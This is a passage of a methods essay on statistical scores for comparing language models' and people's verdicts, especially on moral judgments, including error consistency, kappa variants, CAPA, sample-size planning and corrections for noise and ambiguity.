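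We can fix this by taking the answer key from people who are not being compared. With five annotators, we can compare any two using the majority vote of the other three as the key, then compare the model with one of those two using the same key. The human ceiling and the model's score are then based on equally reliable keys. With only three annotators, the key would be a single person's verdict.

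*Ex Machina* (2016) takes a similar approach to online comments that might contain personal attacks. The researchers randomly split each comment's annotators into a group of ten, whose pooled judgment served as the truth, and a smaller group, whose pooled judgment served as a prediction of it. Their model predicted the truth better than groups of three people did. This tests accuracy fairly, but it requires many annotators, and because they are reshuffled for each comment, it doesn't track any one person's errors across comments.

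A scoring method can also leave people out without forming a majority. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) set aside one annotator at a time. For each case, they calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person set aside. Suppose Ann condemns an act, and Ben, Cara and the model do not. With Ann set aside, the model matches both Ben and Cara while Ann matches neither, so the model does better. With Ben set aside, he and the model each match only Cara, so they tie.

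The test compares the share of cases in which the model does at least as well as a given annotator with the share in which that annotator does at least as well as the model. The model wins against the annotator if its share is significantly larger than the annotator's share minus a small allowance for the cost of human labour. It passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. On nine of the ten datasets in the study, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

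This test requires the same people to annotate many of the same cases, which often doesn't happen. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by drawing at least three human verdicts for each case, replacing one with the model's, and checking whether the verdicts still agree as well as before. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations.

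Both tests work well for deciding whether a model can replace an annotator. But they measure agreement on verdicts, so a model could pass by predicting the typical verdict from superficial cues. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of annotators, whose votes rarely decide how well a panel agrees.

### More than two verdicts

Suppose people can call an act forbidden, permitted, praiseworthy or required. Two judges who both depart from the key may then give different verdicts, so observed overlap no longer equals outcome agreement. Error consistency counts this case as a match, as it did with the mistaken bear. Response kappa counts it as a disagreement, and it works with any number of verdicts.

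In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) propose two further scores, which they tested on images and videos. They compare the problem to marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students may fail the same question for unrelated reasons but may share a misunderstanding if they keep choosing the same wrong answers.

Their *misclassification agreement* uses only the cases that both judges got wrong. It is Cohen's kappa on the answers they gave to those cases:

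misclassification agreement = (share with the same wrong answer − chance) / (1 − chance)

chance = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

Here a₁ is the share of these cases on which one judge gave answer 1, b₁ is the same share for the other judge, and so on for each answer. Suppose the person and the model both depart from the majority on 20 acts. Each calls ten forbidden and ten required, and they give the same verdict on 14, a share of 0.7. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so misclassification agreement is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. With only two possible verdicts, the score would be pointless, since two judges who both depart from the majority must have given the same answer.

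*Class-level error similarity* doesn't compare individual cases. For each correct answer, it compares the mix of wrong answers that each judge gave instead. If the key is "permitted", for example, one judge's errors may be mostly "forbidden" and the other's mostly "required". Call the shares of the possible wrong answers *a* for one judge and *b* for the other, and let *m* be the average of *a* and *b*. The distance between the two mixes, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

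D = ½ × sum of a log(a/m) + ½ × sum of b log(b/m)

where the sums run over the possible answers. Identical mixes have a distance of 0. Xu and colleagues add half a count to each answer so that rare answers don't distort the result. They then average D over the correct answers, giving more weight to those with more errors, and calculate

class-level error similarity = 1 / (1 + average D)

The formula in the main text of their paper weights each D by the number of errors, while the appendix uses the share of errors. The appendix version is better, because weighting by the number of errors would lower the similarity just because the test had more cases. Its scores shouldn't be read as kappas, though. With natural logarithms, D can't exceed 0.69, so even judges whose wrong answers have nothing in common score 0.59.

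It can compare two judges who have not seen the same cases. A researcher could compare a new model with people from an old study that published only a table of correct and given answers. But the method cannot show whether the judges agree on particular cases. Two judges who mistake "permitted" for "forbidden" at the same rate would look identical, even if they did so on entirely different acts.

To find out whether similar errors go with similar processing, Xu and colleagues compared these scores with centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs internally. Here are the rank correlations on 17 datasets, with the averages calculated from their published figures:

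| Score | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error consistency | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Misclassification agreement | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Class-level error similarity | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Similar errors usually indicated similar internal representations, but the new scores were no better than error consistency at indicating this. Misclassification agreement did worst on ordinary colour photographs, which the networks got right 98% of the time, leaving almost no shared errors. Class-level error similarity did worst on a set of kitchen videos in which a few activities were far more common than the rest.

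All of these correlations come from pairs of networks. Xu and colleagues had no comparable internal measurements from people, and they say further work must establish whether the relationship holds between people and machines. Misclassification agreement is still useful for the more modest purpose of checking whether a model and a person who both depart from the majority do so in the same direction.

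### Graded verdicts

So far, we have treated every verdict as all or nothing. But a language model usually assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its top answer doesn't show how close the decision was. If one model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, they will appear to disagree, but they will appear to agree if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.51.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in a score called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). They designed it to compare language models, and used it to show that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. For each case, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each answer and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked one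 at random according to its probabilities. The average of these sums over all cases is the observed agreement.

The observed agreement doesn't require a key, but the correction for chance does. Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. Then

chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1 / (number of options − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

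The fraction is there because two models that are both wrong may choose different wrong answers. To calculate chance agreement, Goel and colleagues assume that each model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers. They don't use how often each model picks option A or B, because reordering the options in a multiple-choice test doesn't change the question. The same applies when people choose the better of two AI responses, since "response A" is a different response each time. But "forbidden" and "required" have fixed meanings, and a judge may strongly prefer one of them. Goel and colleagues suggest using each model's actual rates of wrong answers in such cases.

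They also give an example with two cases and two options. The first option is correct in one case and the second in the other:

| Correct answer | First model's probabilities | Second model's probabilities | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| Second option | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

The observed agreement is 0.61. Each model gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.55, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.21. Error consistency is 1, because both models' top answers were right in one case and wrong in the other. Goel and colleagues report a response kappa of 0, but it is undefined (0/0), since both models always chose the first option.

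CAPA's formula reduces to the one for error consistency when there are two options and each model gives its chosen answer a probability of 1. The observed agreement is then the share of cases where the models' answers match, which for two options is the same as the observed overlap. The average probability of the correct answer is accuracy, and the fraction equals 1.

When CAPA is calculated from probabilities for two options, it is still twice a covariance divided by (1 − chance agreement), as error consistency is. It therefore measures whether the two models become more or less confident in the correct answer on the same cases. If both models give the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on every case, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0 even though the models are identical. A low CAPA may therefore mean that the models are unsure, or that their confidence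 doesn't vary between cases, rather than that they differ.

Comparing a model with people adds a difficulty, because a person normally gives one verdict and no probabilities. We could give each verdict a probability of 1, but we would then be comparing graded judgments with all-or-nothing ones. Alternatively, if seven of ten people condemn an act, we could give "wrong" a probability of 0.7. The observed agreement would then be the chance that the model matches a randomly chosen person. But 0.7 describes how divided the group is, not how sure anyone in it was, and the answer key would again have to come from other people.

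### Choosing a score

The choice depends mainly on what we want to know:

| Question about the model and people | Score | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Do they give the same verdicts more often than their rates of condemnation predict? | Response kappa | Verdicts with fixed meanings, none of them too dominant |
| Do they depart from the majority on the same cases? | Error consistency | A key from other people, and enough departures to compare |
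| When they both depart, do they give the same verdict? | Misclassification agreement | At least three possible verdicts and many shared departures |
| Do they replace the majority's verdict with similar ones, even on different cases? | Class-level error similarity | At least three verdicts with fixed meanings, and a key |
| Does their confidence in the majority's verdict rise and fall together? | CAPA | Probabilities and a key |
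| Could the model replace an annotator? | Leave-one-out or panel test | At least three human verdicts per case |

For moral questions with two verdicts, it makes sense to start with response kappa and error consistency, and to publish the individual verdicts so that others can try a different key. If only three people judged each case, error consistency can't be used until there are more annotators. Whichever score is used, the human ceiling should use the same cases, kind of key and method of calculating chance agreement as the model's result.

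## How many cases are needed and when two scores can be compared

The person and the model who each named 90 of 100 pictures correctly had an error consistency (kappa) of 0.22, which depends heavily on the three pictures both got wrong. With the same accuracies, kappa would have been 0.33 if they had shared four errors and 0.11 if they had shared two. Another 100 pictures of the same kind could easily have given either result.

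### The uncertainty in a single kappa

Klein and colleagues recommend estimating this uncertainty by *bootstrapping*. A computer draws 100 cases at random from the 100 that the judges answered, putting each one back after drawing it, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. Each case keeps both judges' results. The computer calculates kappa for this sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the values. The range of the remaining values is the 95% interval. In the example, about one resample in 20 contains none of the three shared errors, which makes kappa negative.

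Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969), in *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, give a formula that needs no resampling. It replaced Cohen's original one, which made intervals too wide. For two equally accurate judges, it simplifies to

standard error = √(Q / number of cases)

Q = (1 − kappa) × [(1 − kappa)(1 − 2 × kappa) + kappa × (2 − kappa) / (1 − chance overlap)]

In the example, kappa is 0.222 and chance overlap is 0.82, so Q = 0.778 × (0.432 + 0.395 / 0.18) = 2.04. With 100 cases, the standard error is √(2.04 / 100) = 0.143. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa, from −0.06 to 0.50. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the standard error falls to 0.045 and the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.31.

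The wider interval includes 0, as well as 0.331 and 0.489, the human ceilings on the cue-conflict images and the silhouettes. So with 100 pictures we couldn't tell whether the model's errors are independent of people's or as similar to theirs as one person's are to another's, but with 1,000 we could rule out both possibilities.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of known accuracy and found that standard 95% intervals from 100 cases contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small tests. For statistics that come from a two-by-two table, they suggest adding one to each of the four counts, using the result to generate thousands of plausible tables, and calculating the statistic for each. This method worked well for another non-linear score, but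 they didn't try it on kappa. Adding an imaginary shared error to three real ones could shift kappa noticeably, so the method would need to be checked before using it here.

A significance test estimates only how often two independent judges would produce a kappa this far from 0. Klein and colleagues first work out which accuracies are plausible for each judge given the results. In each simulation, they draw one of these accuracies for each judge, simulate two judges with those accuracies who err independently, and calculate kappa. The p-value is the share of simulations in which kappa is at least as far from 0 as the observed kappa. *HumanVQA* estimated what chance would produce in a similar way, giving each model 100 simulated counterparts with its exact accuracy and randomly placed errors.

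If two judges each make exactly ten errors among 100 pictures, and the errors fall at random, they will share three or more 6% of the time, so the example is not significant by the usual 5% standard. If they shared 30 errors among 1,000 pictures, where chance predicts ten, luck would be a very implausible explanation. But a significant result only shows that kappa isn't 0, which could happen merely because both judges find complicated cases harder than simple ones.

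### Kappa as a share of copied answers

Klein and colleagues' copying model, which reads kappa as the share of results that a model copied from a person, assumes in its simple form that the two are equally accurate. A more general version multiplies that share, *c*, by a mismatch factor *f*:

kappa = c × f

f = 2p₁(1 − p₁) / (1 − chance overlap)

Here p₁ is the person's accuracy, and the chance overlap is calculated from the model's accuracy on all the cases, including those it copied. The formula follows from the covariance form of kappa. The two scores are identical on the copied cases and unrelated on the others, so their covariance is *c* × p₁(1 − p₁). If the two accuracies are equal, *f* is 1 and kappa equals *c*. The same relation holds for response kappa, with rates of condemnation in place of accuracies.

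Kappa is harder to interpret when the two accuracies differ. Suppose the person is right on 75% of cases, the model is right on 95%, and kappa is 0.27. These figures would result if the model copied 20% of the person's results and got everything else right (*f* = 1.36). They would also result if the person copied 79% of the model's results and got everything else wrong (*f* = 0.35). Neither scenario is meant literally, but they show that the same kappa can correspond to very different amounts of copying, depending on whom we treat as the original.

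The copying model is more useful for planning. A researcher can choose two accuracies and a target kappa, work out the *c* that would produce them, simulate many experiments, and see how much the measured kappa varies. When Klein and colleagues did this for a true kappa of 0.5, the interval at 400 cases was still about 0.2 wide, which is roughly as large as the gap between people and models in the 2021 vision study.

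### Judges who match the key at different rates

A kappa of 0.27 is also the highest that judges with accuracies of 95% and 75% can reach. As Geirhos and colleagues show, observed overlap can't exceed 1 minus the difference between the accuracies, because the more accurate judge must be right on at least that share of cases where the other is wrong. Here the limit is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Chance overlap is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725, so

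highest possible kappa = (0.80 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) = 0.27

The limit falls quickly as the accuracies move apart:

| Share of cases on which a person matches the key | Highest possible kappa with a model that matches it on 95% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 85% | 0.46 |
| 80% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.27 |

For value judgments, this penalises a model that follows the majority more closely than individual people do. Some models could do this. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 555 Americans rate how appropriate various acts were in various places, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They then asked models to predict the average rating for each of the 555 combinations. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's own ratings were. Gemini 2.5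 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%. Participants gave their own views while the models predicted a group's, so the study shows that the models could follow the majority this closely, but not that they would if asked for their own verdict.

Suppose each person matches the majority on 75% of acts and a model matches it on 95%. The model's score against a person then can't exceed about 0.27, even if the model disagrees with the majority only where that person does too. If the human ceiling is above 0.27, the model must fall short of it.

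With a majority key, the real limit is lower still. On a large panel with two possible verdicts, at most half of the people can depart from the majority on any act, so even if the model departs only on evenly split acts, just half of the people will depart with it each time. Its average kappa with them then can't exceed 0.09, while people's average kappa with one another could be as high as 0.33. A model that had learned the majority's criterion almost perfectly, and slipped only where people are evenly divided, would therefore look much less human-like than the typical person.

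We shouldn't treat a model's shortfall from the human ceiling as evidence of a different criterion when the accuracies alone would produce that shortfall. To account for this, we can report the highest possible kappa next to the observed one, or compare the model with people who match the key about as often as it does. We can also use response kappa, which doesn't penalise a model for matching the majority.

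### Judges who hardly ever err

If one judge never errs, kappa is 0 however accurate the other is. For example, if the model is always right, its results match the person's only when the person is right, so the observed overlap equals the person's accuracy. The overlap expected by chance is the same number, so the difference between them is 0. The same happens if a judge is always wrong. In both cases, we can't tell from the 0 whether the judges use the same criterion, because one judge's results don't vary.

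Klein and colleagues also found in simulations that the average kappa falls below its true value when there are few cases and accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. For example, a judge who is right 95% of the time will get through 30 cases without an error about 21% of the time, and kappa will then be 0 (or undefined, if the other judge also makes no errors) whatever its true value is. A small moral dataset full of obvious cases will therefore tend to make a model look less consistent with people than it is.

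### What survived in the vision benchmarks

Klein and colleagues applied these methods to the 2021 comparison of 52 models with people. Each model's score in that study was averaged first over the people who saw each set of images (typically four to six), then over the strengths of each distortion, and then over the 17 kinds of distortion. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the whole calculation 10,000 times.

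The gap between people and models remained, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The ranking was fairly stable, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 between the original order and the resampled ones. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The paper gives this figure as 88%, which doesn't fit its own definition of tau. We can therefore trust a comparison between a model near the top and one near the bottom, but not between models a few places apart.

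Klein and colleagues also re-examined Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and uses error consistency on the 2021 images as one of its behavioural measures. Brain-Score hadn't kept the models' answers to individual images, so they simulated them with the copying model. They had to guess the models' accuracies and used the midpoint of the mathematically possible range. A version of CLIP came first, but any of the top ten models could have been second.

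Klein and colleagues also point out a problem that bootstrapping can't fix. In many of the conditions, models and people had very different accuracies, which capped the kappa between them. People's accuracies were closer to each other's, so for that reason alone we should expect higher kappas between people. The gap between people and models therefore probably overstates how differently they recognise objects, though by how much is unclear.

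### Comparing two models

Two models can differ in how consistent they are with people even if their intervals overlap. When both models have judged the same cases, a hard or unusual case tends to affect both scores, and much of this shared effect cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. Athreya and Malladi therefore note that a *paired bootstrap* of the difference is more precise than a comparison of separate intervals. Each resample uses the same cases for both models, and we calculate the difference between their kappas. If the middle 95% of these differences excludes 0, we have reasonable evidence that the models differ. Some of the 52 vision models with overlapping intervals might differ on this test.

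Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, extends this to several kappas at once, including cases where every judge is compared with the same expert. Francq, Boachie and Vidmar, in *A paradox when comparing two correlated agreement coefficients*, warn that when the kappas are close to their limits, part of the bootstrap distribution can be cut off, so that the interval excludes 0 even though the two scores are nearly the same.

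If the models judged different cases, chance differences between the cases don't cancel out, so comparing the models' scores takes many cases. *Sample-Size Calculations for Cohen's Kappa* (Cantor, 1996) gives the formula. Suppose all judges depart from the key on 20% of cases, and we want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level. We would need about 500 cases per model to distinguish a kappa of 0.2 from one of 0.4, and about 2,000 per model to distinguish 0.2 from 0.3.

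### Planning a set of moral cases

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 cases per judge, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They also recommend that people be right on exactly half of the cases, which seems to contradict the accuracy recommendation.

The two pieces of advice have different purposes. When the person is right half the time, the mismatch factor *f* is 1 whatever the model's accuracy, so kappa always equals the share of the person's results that the model copied. Having people be right 75% of the time is a practical compromise. It leaves plenty of errors to compare, and people stay more motivated when they aren't failing half the time. *f* also stays fairly close to 1, ranging only from 0.88 to 1.15 as a model's accuracy goes from 65% to 85%.

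Klein and colleagues hope that comparing models with people who are right half the time will also keep accurate models from looking less human-like just because they are accurate. This works only in part, because a model that is right 95% of the time can share very few of those people's errors, so its kappa with them can't exceed 0.10.

Aiming for people to be right half the time makes little sense for moral questions with two verdicts. In a task with 16 categories, being right half the time is far better than guessing. But with two verdicts and the majority verdict as the key, people average 50% only if every case splits them evenly, and the key is then close to arbitrary. A 75% target is more sensible, and it means choosing cases on which a fair number of people dissent.

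This table uses Cantor's figures to show how far a 95% interval extends on each side of a kappa of 0.2, if both judges depart from the key equally often:

| Number of cases | 10% departures | 20% departures | 30% departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±0.50 | ±0.41 | ±0.37 |
| 100 | ±0.28 | ±0.22 | ±0.20 |
| 500 | ±0.12 | ±0.10 | ±0.09 |
| 1,000 | ±0.09 | ±0.07 | ±0.06 |

With 30 cases, kappa is close to useless. Its confidence interval runs from well below 0 to above most human ceilings, and the formula isn't reliable for so few cases. Publishing the verdicts and discussing the disagreements one by one would be better.

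*Moral Safety in LLMs* has 100 dilemmas, which is enough to detect strong consistency but not to place a model precisely between independence and the human ceiling. With 500 cases, as in the study by Machidon and colleagues, we could distinguish a kappa of 0.2 from both 0 and 0.4, but probably not one model's 0.2 from another's 0.3. About 270 cases with 30% departures are as informative as 500 with 10%. But researchers who select divisive cases should use a separate group of people to find them, since a few people may happen to disagree about a case that isn't divisive.

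Divisive cases need more annotators. If each person has a 75% chance of giving the verdict that most of the population would give, the majority of a three-person panel will give the opposite verdict on about 16% of cases, compared with 10% for a panel of five and 3% for a panel of 11. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) had many people rate each conversation as safe or unsafe, and the raters split about evenly on roughly a quarter of the conversations. The usual three to five annotators could have missed much of that disagreement.

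Mistakes in the key also inflate error consistency, because two judges who both match the true majority where the key is wrong will seem to share an error. Suppose two judges each match the true majority on 90% of cases, and their errors are independent. If the key is wrong on a random 10% of cases, their kappa rises from 0 to 0.39. The human ceiling also rises when it uses the same key, so with few annotators it is safer to compare a model with the ceiling than with 0.

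Whether a fixed budget is better spent on more cases or more annotators depends on the score. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports more stable rankings when each document gets one rating than when half as many documents get two. But in the simulations of *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), extra ratings per case helped more on two of three measures. One of these was average distance from the human ratings, where separating two models took at least 25 ratings per case even with 1,000 cases. Error consistency requires enough annotators for a dependable key. After that, adding cases probably helps more, because the number of shared departures limits the score's precision.

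New cases help less if they are variations on old ones. Researchers often write moral scenarios as variants of a few stories, changing a name, a relationship or the amount of harm. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such reuse with maths problems. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each.

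A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a set of variants is worth:

effective number of cases = number of cases / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where *m* is the number of variants per story and ρ measures how similar the results are within a story, from 0 (no more alike than results from different stories) to 1 (identical). For 500 scenarios made from 50 stories, *m* is 10. If ρ were 0.74, as for the maths templates, they would be worth only about 65 independent cases. If it were 0.037, as for coding tasks from the same software project, they would be worth 375. Those figures describe accuracy, and ρ for shared moral errors could be anywhere in between, so it is worth estimating from a pilot.

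The bootstrap should then resample whole stories with all their variants. This works only if there are enough stories. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% with ten.

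## Telling different criteria apart from noise and ambiguous cases

Researchers can misread kappa even when they have enough cases to measure it precisely. Two judges can have a high kappa merely because they find the same cases hard. Inconsistent answers can also make kappa low for judges who use identical criteria.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Suppose that 80 of 100 acts are clear, and that a person and a model both match the majority on all of them. The other 20 are so unclear that each judge flips a coin. On average, the results will look like this:

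| | Both match the key | Exactly one matches | Both depart | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 clear acts | 80 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 20 unclear acts | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| All 100 acts | 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.44 |

Each judge matches the key on 90 acts, so chance overlap is 0.82. The observed overlap is 0.90, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. That is twice the kappa in the example of the 100 pictures, even though the two coins are independent, because the chance correction treats each judge as equally likely to err on any act, while all the errors fall among the same 20.

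If *u* is the share of unclear cases, kappa in this example is (1 − *u*) / (2 − *u*). It is 0 when every case is unclear and approaches 0.5 as unclear cases become rare. So adding clear cases raises kappa, even though we learn nothing from them about how either judge decides the unclear ones.

Comparing the model with the human ceiling doesn't solve this. If people also answer at random on the unclear acts, the ceiling is 0.44 too, and the model reaches it. We could then conclude that the model and people find the same acts clear, but not that they use the same criteria to decide the rest.

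### Scoring by level of consensus

The solution is to calculate separate scores for cases on which people agree and cases on which they are divided. For the 20 unclear acts above, kappa is 0, but it would be 1 if both judges had settled those acts the same way. Response kappa is the safer score for the divided cases because the majority label is nearly arbitrary when people are evenly split.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that rate short texts about software. In one dataset, six people rated how well each of 400 notes explained the reason for a change to a program. The paper measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but suits graded ratings. GPT-4's alpha with the median human rating was 0.75, while people's alpha with one another was 0.69, so GPT-4 seemed to do better than people.

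But a median is less noisy than one person's rating, which makes it easier to agree with. The fairer comparison is between GPT-4 and a person whom the researchers score against the median of the other five:

| Human ratings of the note | Notes | One person with the other five | GPT-4 with all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 85 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| One point apart at most | 115 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Further apart | 200 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
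| All notes | 400 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

GPT-4 was almost level with people overall but well behind them on the notes that people agreed about. Its small lead on the disputed notes was not statistically significant.

Even that lead may come from how the researchers chose the disputed notes. Suppose three annotators flip coins and we keep only the cases on which they split 2–1. In each case, one of the three pairs agrees, so the annotators agree with one another 33% of the time. A model that also flips a coin agrees with each of them 50% of the time. It scores higher only because we selected cases on which the annotators disagreed.

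He and colleagues found this effect in real ratings. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo led people by 0.43. They then put a person in the model's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries were disputed. That person led by 0.48 on one set of summaries and 0.39 on another, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo under the same procedure.

Using separate people to pick the disputed cases also avoids this. When He and colleagues used some of the six raters to sort the programmers' notes and the others for the comparison, GPT-4's lead on disputed notes fell from 0.06 to 0.03. A moral dataset with three annotators per case has too few annotators for such a split.

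### Noise in the verdicts

Ambiguity can make judges look more alike than they are, but noise makes them look less alike. A simple model from signal detection theory, which studies decisions made under uncertainty, shows by how much. Each judge has a *decision variable*, a graded internal quantity such as how wrong an act seems, and condemns the act if this exceeds a threshold. If both decision variables follow a normal distribution across the cases and each threshold is at the mean, then

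agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where *r* is the correlation between the two decision variables. Unrelated judges (*r* = 0) agree half the time, and judges with *r* = 1 always agree. We can also turn the formula round to estimate *r* from the verdicts:

r = sin(π × (agreement − 1/2))

The person and the model each condemned 50 of 100 acts and agreed on 86, so their *r* is about 0.90. This result has at least two very different explanations.

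Both judges may apply the same criterion but with some random variation, so that an act seems a little worse on one occasion than on another. To explain their disagreement, the variation would need a standard deviation about a third as large as that of the underlying judgment. Each judge would then repeat its own verdict only 86% of the time.

Two judges who are not noisy but weigh things differently can also agree on 86% of acts. Suppose harm and rule-breaking vary independently and by the same amount. The judges will agree this often if one goes only by harm and the other gives rule-breaking slightly less than half as much weight as harm. If harm and rule-breaking are instead correlated at 0.90 across the acts, a judge who uses only harm and one who uses only rule-breaking will agree just as often.

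### Asking each judge twice

We can distinguish these explanations by giving both judges the same cases again. The noisy judges will change 14% of their verdicts, and the noiseless judges will change none. Putting each judge's agreement with itself into the second formula gives its *reliability*, the correlation between its decision variables on the two occasions. We can then estimate what the correlation between the judges would be without noise:

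corrected r = r / √(reliability of one judge × reliability of the other)

The correlation corrected for noise is 0.90 / √(0.90 × 0.90) = 1 for the noisy judges, so they share a criterion, and 0.90 / √(1 × 1) = 0.90 for the noiseless judges, so they don't.

Most real comparisons will fall in between. Suppose a person repeats 80% of their verdicts (a reliability of 0.81), a model repeats 97% (0.996), and the two agree on 75% of cases (*r* = 0.71). The corrected correlation is 0.71 / √(0.81 × 0.996) = 0.79. Without noise, the two would agree on about 79% of cases, so noise explains only a small part of their disagreement.

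If the model and the person had shared a criterion, they would have agreed on about 85% of cases despite the noise. That is more often than the person agrees with themselves on a second attempt, because the model adds almost no noise of its own. A model can therefore reach this level of agreement without being superhuman in any interesting sense.

The correction assumes that the noise on the two occasions is independent. A person who remembers their first answer may repeat it, which would make them look more reliable than they are. The correction also assumes that the criterion stays the same, so a person who thinks again and changes their mind will look noisy.

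### How consistent people are

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated some comparisons over up to ten sessions in two weeks, changing the layout to make them harder to recognise. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on uncontroversial comparisons and 86–88% of the time on controversial ones. Allowing for differences between people, two answers from the same person to a controversial comparison matched roughly 80% of the time.

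On the most divisive comparison, the answers split 53% to 47%, so two different people would match only about half the time. People matched themselves more often than that. If they had all answered at random, they would have matched themselves only half the time too. If they had shared a criterion and been equally noisy, they would have matched one another as often as they matched themselves. The difference is good evidence that they had different criteria.

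Repeat testing can therefore distinguish divisive cases where everyone is unsure from those where people have fairly settled but opposite views. The two look the same when we know only how the votes split.

The pattern of changes also fits a decision variable with a threshold. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients. On the controversial comparisons, people changed their answers more often when these weights gave the two patients similar scores (the rank correlation between the stability of answers and the gap in scores was 0.54). They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, which suggests they weren't just being careless.

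*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* describes an earlier study in which people judged five dilemmas twice, at least eight days apart. People's average responses in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.66, which the researchers took as a sign of high consistency. But someone who reverses two verdicts in opposite directions keeps the same average.

To find out whether the criterion itself had changed, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They used a score like Cohen's kappa to measure how closely the models' predictions agreed, an idea they credit partly to the 2020 vision study. Of 404 people, 55 gave relatively unstable answers but had relatively stable models, which is what noise around a fixed criterion would produce. Another 153 had both relatively unstable answers and relatively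 unstable models. Because Keswani and colleagues divided people at the median, we can't tell from these numbers how many people changed their criteria.

Fitted models are noisy too. Boerstler and colleagues simulated judges who always followed one fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated judge agreed on only 88–90% of comparisons, and for real people the average was 80–85%. Even a genuine change is hard to interpret. Some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study came to rely on fewer facts over time, which could mean they were tired or had worked out what mattered to them.

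### Estimating the decision variable directly

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) estimated decision variables from internal activity rather than from verdicts. They used recordings from the visual areas of two monkeys that had looked at 3,200 pictures in eight categories, and showed the same pictures to image-recognition networks.

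For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they reduced the activity of a brain or network to 25 dimensions and found the direction that best separated the two categories. A picture's position along this direction was its decision variable. They then correlated two observers' decision variables separately within each category, because pooling the categories would have produced a high correlation between any two observers who could tell cars from chairs.

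They dealt with noise by splitting the neurons or network units into two random halves and estimating a decision variable from each. They used the correlation between an observer's two estimates as the measure of reliability, then applied the same kind of correction as for repeated verdicts. Their method recovers the true correlation if the noise in the two halves is independent and equally large.

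The corrected correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys but averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet resembled the monkeys less. The monkeys were not sorting the pictures, so the method shows what decisions their brain activity could best support, which may differ from those they would make.

Qian and colleagues also re-examined the line drawings in the 2020 vision study. They found that kappa tended to be lower when two judges differed more in accuracy, and they conclude that these differences explain at least part of the low kappas between people and networks.

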